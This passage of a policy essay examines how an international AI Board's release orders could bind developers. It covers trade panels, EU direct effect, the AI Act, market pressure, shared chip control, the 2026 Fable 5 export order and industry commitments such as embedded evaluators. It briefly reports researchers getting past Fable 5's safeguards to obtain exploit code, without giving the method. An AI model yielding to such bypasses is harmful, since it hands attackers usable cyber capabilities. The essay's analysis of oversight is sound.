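Congress can close this gap by passing a law in advance. The Supreme Court has pointed out that Congress has done this before. Under a 1966 law, for example, American courts enforce money awards from the World Bank's centre for investment disputes as if a state court had made them. An AI law could make the Board's orders enforceable in American courts. Congress would have to pass it before the Board started work, because there would be only twelve days between the Board's decision and Kestrel's release.

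### Trade panels that overrule American agencies

The United States already lets panels that include foreigners overrule its officials on one subject, extra duties on Canadian and Mexican goods. When the US Commerce Department imposes these duties because it has decided that goods are unfairly cheap or subsidised, the exporter can challenge the decision before a binational panel instead of an American court. The North American Free Trade Agreement provided for these panels from 1994, and its 2020 replacement, the USMCA, kept them.

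Each of the two countries in the dispute picks two of the five panel members, and the countries agree on the fifth or draw lots. The panel reviews what an American court would have reviewed: whether the agency followed American law and had enough evidence. It can uphold the decision or send it back to the agency. The agency must then act on the panel's ruling, which no American court can review.

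A long dispute over Canadian softwood lumber showed how much a government can still resist an international panel's rulings. The panel repeatedly rejected a US agency's finding that the imports threatened American sawmills. In September 2004 the agency reversed the finding but protested that the panel had exceeded its powers. The US government kept collecting duties on the lumber, relying on a new finding from a separate dispute at the World Trade Organization. The two countries settled in 2006, and the United States returned about $4 billion of the roughly $5 billion it had collected.

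American critics think the panels are unconstitutional. Under the Constitution, only the president, the courts and heads of departments may appoint officials who use significant federal power, and the Senate must confirm the most senior ones. Panel members are not appointed this way, and three of the five may be Canadian. Critics also object that the panels do the work of federal judges, who have life tenure to protect their independence.

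Defenders reply that panel members are not American officials, because they serve for a single case under an agreement between countries. They add that Congress could have left import duties to the government without any court review, so it may also choose an unusual reviewer. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed two challenges, in 1997 and 2006, without deciding who was right. It dismissed the first because the challengers could not show that the panels had harmed them, and the second because of the lumber settlement. Congress had also allowed the president to accept panel decisions on the country's behalf if the courts ever struck down the system.

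The Board would be harder to defend than the panels, which apply American law to an American agency's decision. The Board would apply a treaty's safety standard to a company's own product, and it would keep making new decisions that Congress had never seen. The appeals court's doubts about delegation, which Zaring reports, came from a similar case. In 2006 an environmental group asked the court to enforce a limit on methyl bromide, a pesticide, that the members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to after the United States ratified the treaty. The court refused because it did not think the members' later decisions had become American law.

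Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by putting the safety standard into American law and having an American official sign each order. The official could refuse to sign only on a few grounds, such as a clear error of fact. This would probably satisfy more judges, but an official who wanted to protect Kestrel could keep looking for such an error until the release date had passed.

### Orders that apply without a national law

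The European Union has removed the need for a new national law each time. In 1960 Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8% duty instead of the previous 3%. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. A Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether the company could rely on the treaty without a Dutch law that repeated it.

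In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the European Court of Justice held that a private company could rely on the EEC Treaty in a national court, because the treaty had created a new legal order that gave rights to people as well as to states. Under this doctrine, called direct effect, a national court applies an international rule as it stands. A year later the Court ruled that European law overrides national law.

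Van Gend en Loos used direct effect against a government, but the Board would need something similar against a company, which EU law also provides. An EU regulation applies in every member state as soon as it takes effect, and a Commission decision binds the company to which it is addressed. If the Commission fines a company, national authorities have to collect the money. They may check that the decision is authentic, but not whether the company deserved the fine.

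The AI Act is a regulation of this kind. It gives the Commission, rather than national regulators, the main power over general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
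| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or independent experts, and ask for access to it, including its source code |
| 93 | Ask the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose Kestrel wants to sell its model in the EU. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts could warn the Commission about the hospital flaw. The Commission could then open an evaluation, discuss a fix with Kestrel, and make Kestrel's promises legally binding. If that failed, it could ask Kestrel to keep the model off the European market. Kestrel, with a turnover of €20 billion, could be fined up to €600 million if it ignored the request. A company that expected to earn much more than that from an early release might be tempted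 to ignore the request and pay the fine.

The Act doesn't require general approval before release, so Kestrel could put the model on sale while the Commission was still testing it. In the Board's terms, the default is that a release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

Before the Commission fines Kestrel, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Kestrel can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Such cases can take many years. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position, and the courts did not settle until 2024 that most of the Commission's case had failed. Even if a court took only a tenth as long to rule on Kestrel's model, the company would already have replaced it.

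The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. As of late November, it does not appear to have ordered any developer to withdraw a model, so nobody yet knows how quickly it can act or how a large American developer would respond.

The European Commission can act against a company without asking any member state's government, so within the EU its power has the legal form of an international override. But an attacker outside the EU could still use the company's model against a European hospital.

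A worldwide treaty could copy the legal form, but it would work only if national judges accepted it. In 1979 the Andean countries of South America agreed to create a court on the European model, with rules that apply directly in each member state. Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich found in 2009 that the court worked well for patents and trademarks, where national agencies regularly used its rulings, but had much less influence on other subjects. Judges are probably more willing to follow an international court in a routine trademark case than on whether to stop their country's most valuable company from releasing a product.

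### Using access to markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a way to put pressure on companies without giving an international body any power over them. An international organisation would set minimum standards for national oversight. It would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that they had suitable laws and enforced them.

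Members would then pass laws banning imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made with it at any point in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to develop AI. If Kestrel's country lost its certificate, Kestrel would lose its customers in every member state, and other exporters in the country might lose theirs too. They would all have reason to ask their government to regulate Kestrel properly.

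Ho and colleagues' import ban and Belfield's limits on chip sales use the same pressure. Trager and colleagues base their model partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but countries can act on poor supervision themselves. From May 2021 to September 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration rated Mexico's supervision below international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, even if their planes were safe.

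This put pressure on Mexico, but the required changes took 28 months. A similar process would not stop a release in twelve days. Certification is better suited to getting a country to build a competent regulator, which would then have to judge Kestrel's model. If a certified regulator made a mistake, the organisation would have no power to correct it.

AI also crosses borders more easily than aircraft do. An airline must land its planes at airports, where officials can inspect them, while a customer abroad can reach Kestrel's model over the internet. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether an engineer had used the model to design a car. A ban could therefore work fairly well against Kestrel's contracts with hospitals and banks, but badly against users who hide their location.

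An import ban could also conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between trading partners, with exceptions for health and national security. Kestrel's country could challenge a ban, as other countries challenged the EU's restrictions on hormone-treated beef, and demand scientific evidence of the danger. The drafters could put the import rules into the AI treaty, but a country outside the treaty would keep its WTO rights.

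The threat would also be weak if the United States did not join, because members that needed American models for cyberdefence might certify the country regardless of what its regulators did.

### Sharing control of the chips

The fourth route would work even if Kestrel and its government both refused to obey. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the members of an agreement jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Large groups of chips would keep running only with permission from the other members. If Kestrel trained a forbidden model, those members could withhold permission and the training would stop.

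A safe-deposit box works similarly if opening it takes both the bank's key and the customer's. Neither can open it alone, so neither has to trust the other's promise not to.

Finke hopes that states will build such a system but assumes in his analysis that they have not. Without it, he argues, the great powers would face only minor material pressure to keep an agreement, and their main reason to comply would be their reputation. If Kestrel's government defied an order it disliked, it would therefore lose other countries' trust, but the order itself would not shut down any computers.

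The members would first have to agree on how many of them it would take to stop the chips. Suppose all thirty must give permission every month, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing for a bad reason, such as an unrelated quarrel. The chance that at least one refuses in a given month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A majority rule would make accidental stoppages very rare, but sixteen allied governments could still use it against their rivals.

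States would also have to replace or modify the chips they already own and prevent tampering. Governments that use the same data centres for intelligence work are unlikely to let foreigners switch those centres off. Like nuclear-style inspection, this route suits training runs better than finished models, and it is still only a proposal.

### How the United States stopped Fable 5

Except for shared control of chips, these routes depend on a public authority willing to act against a company. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly a national government can act when it wants to, and how little explanation it may have to give.

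Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of approved partners for defending computer systems. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, 2026). By midnight it had disabled both models worldwide.

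#### The legal basis

The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world, including those employed by Anthropic.

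The letter fit the law poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

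It is also uncertain whether Anthropic exported anything. Someone in London who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review therefore considers the legal basis novel and uncertain.

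Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, although he wrote before the letter became public. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out cyberattacks, but he doubted that using a model from abroad is itself an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members did not think existing law was enough.

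#### The disputed flaw

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

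Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that each could write the same code. The company stood to benefit from that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself, according to S&P Global (2026). But the letter to Anthropic contained no details of the concern, and neither side published enough evidence for an outsider to tell which was right.

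If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the government stopped Fable 5 for something that competitors' models could also do. A Board that applied one standard to every developer would have had to stop those models too or let Fable 5 continue. Anthropic argued that the first option would halt almost every new frontier release.

#### Effects beyond the intended targets

The order cut off people who had nothing to do with the suspected danger. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. This interrupted some of the independent testing that might have helped settle the dispute. A rule against foreigners can also exclude engineers who would help fix a flaw.

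Yet if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept access to both models. Export law is designed to keep technology away from foreigners, so it is a poor substitute for product safety law.

Key thought the immediate disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. It would have been much greater if banks or hospitals had already built the model into their daily work. The order still changed how another developer behaved. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. S&P Global quotes Kessler as telling Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore its voluntary testing process.

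#### How the order ended

Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

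Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had stopped them. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, as Justia's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. A court may still consider whether officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

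Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over export controls on Fable 5 because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

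A law enforcing the Board's orders could be as fast as this procedure and add safeguards it lacked, including written reasons and a quick appeal to someone outside the department that issued the order. It would still work only while the company controlled the model. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's computers served as one in June, but a company that has published its model's weights no longer has one.

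## Whether AI developers would accept being overruled

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under threat of criminal penalties, so its compliance is weak evidence of what a developer would accept voluntarily. The Board would need some willing developers, because developers hold the models and most of the evidence about them, and they lobby the governments that would have to sign the treaty.

Kestrel could let outsiders watch its work, see its test results and publish what they found, even when the findings embarrassed it, and still decide for itself whether to release the model on 1 June. It would accept being overruled only if it let somebody else stop the release. In 2026, developers were much more willing to offer access and allow publication than to let others stop a release.

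### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, staff-level access. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears*.

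The evaluators report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei considers them essential to any agreement on pace, because without them nobody could verify that a company was complying.

By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had office space and company computers at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but the company says it will generally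 try to share such details when a question of risk really requires them.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

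These terms came out of hard bargaining. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Altman's pledge covered access but left the details for later. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because protecting its trade secrets turned out to be expensive and awkward.

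If Kestrel had admitted METR on Anthropic's terms, the evaluators could have seen the test results in April and warned managers that the fix was unproven. In May they could have published that warning, leaving out the prompts attackers would need. Customers might then have hesitated, and Kestrel might have postponed the release. But Kestrel could also have published a reply and gone ahead on 1 June.

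Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, whereas METR can only report one. Anthropic also chose METR, while a bank can't choose its supervisors. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticizes the whole plan on similar grounds, arguing that Anthropic's one unilateral step lets others verify what it does, while every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else.

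Embedded evaluators could still make a binding Board more practical. The Board has only 60 days to judge Kestrel's model, and it could start with evidence from evaluators who had watched the training for months. The Board would have to appoint these evaluators itself, or at least approve them.

### Who could stop a release under each proposal

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed giving the government power to stop releases. It called for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft designs. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

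That is an override, and it would cover Kestrel's hospital flaw, but a national government would hold the power. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their standards in a coalition "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", so Washington could stop Anthropic but an international Board could not. He adds that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble the material for nuclear weapons.

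Amodei's later essays address the pace of development. In September he proposed an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Infobae reports that he compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and said it was at the very edge of what is possible. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the pace of frontier development generally.

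He still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan cannot block a release, and contrasts this with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later.

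Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and which polices brokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, so a mature AI version might also have considerable power. But Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. During that stage, a developer could submit a model, hear about a flaw and release the model anyway.

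The idea quickly found support in Washington. Lawfare traces it from an April proposal to Google's framework in June, and then to a plan that the US Treasury secretary helped develop. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

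The companies agreed to monitor their models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Kestrel and its rival could therefore hire different auditors, undergo different tests and both report success. If an auditor found the hospital flaw, Kestrel's own directors would decide what to do about it.

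In the Paris call, companies pledged to shut down systems when things go wrong. This comes closer to a promise to stop, but each company decides whether things have gone wrong badly enough to require a shutdown.

| Commitment or proposal | Do outsiders watch? | Can they criticise in public? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with some information off limits | Yes, apart from narrow removals | Anthropic |
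| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Promised | Not settled in Altman's pledge | OpenAI |
| Amodei's aviation model | Yes, through mandatory tests | Not the main purpose | A national government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Yes, voluntarily at first | Not the main purpose | The developer, during the voluntary phase |
| White House accord | Yes, through an outside auditor | The auditor reports to a committee of directors | The developer |
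| Paris call | Yes, through some independent testing | Partly, since governments plan to publish non-sensitive results | The developer |

None of the developers behind these commitments offered to obey an independent international body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals from three AI leaders and finds that all three want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Other countries might then follow American decisions with little say in them.

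### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders binding power over some of its decisions. Its Oversight Board, whose members include former judges, journalists and human rights lawyers, began taking cases in October 2020. The board decides whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts and accounts. The board's charter requires Meta to carry out those decisions unless doing so would break the law.

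Meta tried to protect the members of its Oversight Board from pressure. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays them, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for an unwelcome decision. Meta can't take the money back, but it could decline to provide more once the trust runs low. The members are therefore better protected from punishment for a single decision than from a gradual loss of funding.

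The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations are only advice. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta had to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

The best-known case began on 7 January 2021, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. Two weeks later the company asked the Oversight Board to review the suspension. The board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether Facebook's design had amplified Trump's posts.

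On 5 May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but objected that it was indefinite, a penalty Facebook's rules did not include. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published new rules for public figures in times of unrest. It let Trump back in early 2023. The Board, an outside body, had made Facebook justify and change a major decision, but Facebook still chose the length of the penalty.

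The review took 104 days, which was tolerable because the suspension was already in force. A review of the same length that began on 20 March, when Kestrel submitted its evidence, would end a month after the planned release.

Meta's record of complying with its Oversight Board looks good. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the Board had decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. Meta has generally carried out these rulings. By the Board's own count, Meta has acted on roughly three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations, including some that Meta has carried out only in part or is still working on.

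Meta's compliance is weaker evidence about AI developers than it seems, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas Kestrel could lose billions by obeying a single order. Nobody knows whether Meta would have kept its promise if a ruling had forbidden it to launch a major product.

In January 2025 Meta announced, without first consulting the Oversight Board, that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights. The board could still rule on individual posts, but Meta had kept the right to change the rules that the board applied and had now changed many of them.

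If Kestrel created a similar body for its models, it might be able to block a release that broke Kestrel's safety policy. Kestrel could then weaken the policy and submit the model again. An override is binding only if the company can't change the safety standard or dismiss the judge.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by electing directors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the share of the board they elect grows over time to a majority. The directors supervise the chief executive and can replace him. Amodei describes the trust as a way to hold Anthropic to its mission and thinks the industry should explore mechanisms that go further.

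The trustees cannot forbid a particular release. If they believed a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace those they had appointed, and a replacement could easily arrive after the launch. But they can influence decisions that nobody would think to bring before an outside panel, such as how much to spend on safety research. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

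Power over appointments can also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and they did so in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside body that wanted to stop a popular launch might face the same kind of revolt.

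A pledge that no outside body oversees is even easier to undo. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic itself judged whether it was keeping the promise, and it could amend the policy. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

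Anthropic had a serious reason. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the danger remains. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei also argues for flexible rules on the grounds that a company that fixes a list of safety requirements in advance may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Voluntary policies are much easier to correct than laws.

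But a company that can change its own rules to fix mistakes can also drop a good rule when following it becomes burdensome. The pause pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when competitors were close behind, and the pledge no longer applies in that situation. The change may have been sensible for Anthropic, but other developers could not have relied on the original pledge when deciding how far to restrain themselves.

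Amodei offers a partial answer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies often become more interested in that practice. Altman's quick promise of embedded evaluators fits this account. However, such competition probably works best for practices that cost little compared with the staff and customers they attract, and holding back a finished model costs far more.

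A treaty could keep the tests flexible without leaving changes to the company. The Board's technical staff could update the tests every few months, but only governments could change who has the final say and which harms count.

### Why a developer might accept an override

A binding order to every developer removes the main objection to stopping alone, which is that competitors would continue. But a developer's own expected loss can still be much smaller than the harm it risks causing. In an invented example, a developer called Kestrel is worth €100 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing €1 trillion of harm. A two-month delay would prevent that harm, which has an expected value of €10 billion. Kestrel can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of €100 billion, or €1 billion.

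Suppose the delay costs Kestrel €3 billion if its rivals take its customers in the meantime, but only €0.5 billion if the rivals must meet the same safety standard. Kestrel would refuse to delay alone, because €3 billion is more than €1 billion, but it would accept a rule that bound everyone, because €0.5 billion is less. The public would want the delay in either case.

The example also shows why lawsuits are not enough. A company that could pay for all the harm it caused would have reason to delay on its own, but no company could pay for a disaster of this size. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that AI law should add to ordinary liability, not replace it, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from claims. Some developers might accept oversight in the hope of such protection, and they would gain less from oversight under his approach.

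Companies might also prefer a public rule to a private agreement. If Kestrel and its rivals agreed to delay their models, competition authorities could treat them as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and Infobae reports that he wants the US government to grant an exemption from antitrust law. A Board with legal authority over every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary.

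An order can protect directors from their own investors too. If Kestrel postponed its model voluntarily, shareholders might accuse the directors of throwing away profits. They would have a much weaker complaint if the law required the delay.

Public approval also has commercial value. A hospital might hesitate to buy Kestrel's model on the company's assurances but accept it after an independent review. Finally, some developers may come to prefer an independent body to their own government. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), published a few days after the order on Fable 5, argues that neither companies nor governments will accept the other deciding alone. Developers could find a Board that gave reasons and allowed appeals more attractive than a private government letter with a 90-minute deadline.

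### Why a developer might refuse

Delay is expensive even when rivals have to wait, because computers and staff still cost money. Delay costs more when a company is about to sell shares. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to do so in September, and Prothom Alo notes that each new capability can help justify the price. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Its future shareholders would be paying for expected growth, and a Board with power over each new model would make that growth less certain.

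Trade secrets are a more awkward problem, since the details a company most wants to hide may be those that reveal a danger. The way Kestrel trained its model might explain why the fix for the hospital flaw fails, but it might also help a competitor copy the model. Anthropic negotiated over what six evaluators from one American nonprofit could see and publish. An international Board would have members and testers from many countries, some with their own AI companies, so developers would probably demand stricter secrecy from it, which would make its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

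Developers also worry about who would control the oversight body. Hassabis wants the leading developers to fund his standards body, according to Fortune. If Kestrel's rival paid a larger share, Kestrel might suspect that the staff would examine Kestrel's models more harshly. Governments could also abuse the power to overrule developers, so Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring each developer to pay a fixed fee into a common fund as a condition of selling its models would reduce the companies' influence.

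A developer may also sincerely believe that the Board would be wrong. Kestrel's engineers know the model better than anyone outside the company. Embedded evaluators would narrow this gap, but they would not settle how much remaining risk is acceptable, and Kestrel has a financial interest in accepting more of it.

### The charge that large developers want rules to keep others out

Critics suspect that the largest developers ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. The American economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose testing, audits and secure facilities cost any developer €20 million a year. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million would spend 40%. A rule that treated both companies identically could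 therefore help the larger one by driving the start-up out of business.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced accusations of this kind for supporting regulation. He would protect small companies mainly through a computing threshold that limits mandatory tests to the most expensive models. According to Axios, the AI leaders it compared all want the rules to cover only a small class of frontier models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm. A start-up that uses AI to sort invoices would be exempt, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run is not small in the ordinary sense.

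This is a good reply for now, but it gets weaker as cheaper training lets start-ups build models as dangerous as Kestrel's. A fixed threshold would miss those models, and a lower one would bring the start-ups under the rules. The drafters could charge fees in proportion to turnover and provide free testing facilities, so that small companies would pay less to meet the same safety standard.

The benefit to large developers also depends on the kind of rule they support. A paperwork requirement costs them little and may discourage newcomers, but a power to stop releases would mostly restrict large developers, because they train most of the models above the threshold. Amodei's proposal in June would have exposed Anthropic's most valuable products to a government veto. A wish to burden smaller firms therefore does not explain the proposal very well, though Anthropic might expect to pass such tests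 more easily than its competitors.

Critics have a stronger case against the White House accord. The companies that signed it agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Six large companies could write the first draft of rules that later bind everyone else. They have expertise that a regulator needs, but smaller developers and independent researchers would need to help draft the rules, and officials with no stake in any of the companies would have to decide what became law.

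## The objection that international courts overreach and answer to no one

Officials with no stake in any AI company would be hard for the companies to influence, but voters would also struggle to correct them. Critics of international courts make two complaints that would also apply to the Board. The first is that judges interpret the treaty that gives them their powers, so they can gradually claim more power than governments agreed to. The second is that voters who dislike the result can't dismiss the judges, and no single parliament can rewrite the treaty.

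Each complaint makes the other more serious. Overreach would matter less if a parliament could quickly reverse it, and voters might not mind unelected judges who kept to a short list of tasks.

### Whether voters could control an international body

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that international organisations are not democracies and probably cannot be. Citizens struggle to control even their own government's foreign policy, he wrote, so there is little reason to expect citizens of many countries to control an international body. He also thought that real public debate needs parties and candidates who compete for office, and international organisations have no equivalent.

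If most voters in Kestrel's country think the Board is too cautious, they can elect a new government. But that government would be only one of the thirty that can change the treaty, and it could not change the ruling on Kestrel.

In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replies that critics like Dahl compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Democracies deliberately keep some decisions away from voters. They leave approving medicines to experts and let constitutional courts protect minorities from majorities. They also shield some decisions from small, well-organised groups that would otherwise defeat a large but inattentive public. He argues that people who accept independent courts and central banks at home have a reason to accept similar independence in international bodies.

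His point about organised groups applies well to AI, because developers can lobby against the Board more easily than the hospital patients it protects can defend it.

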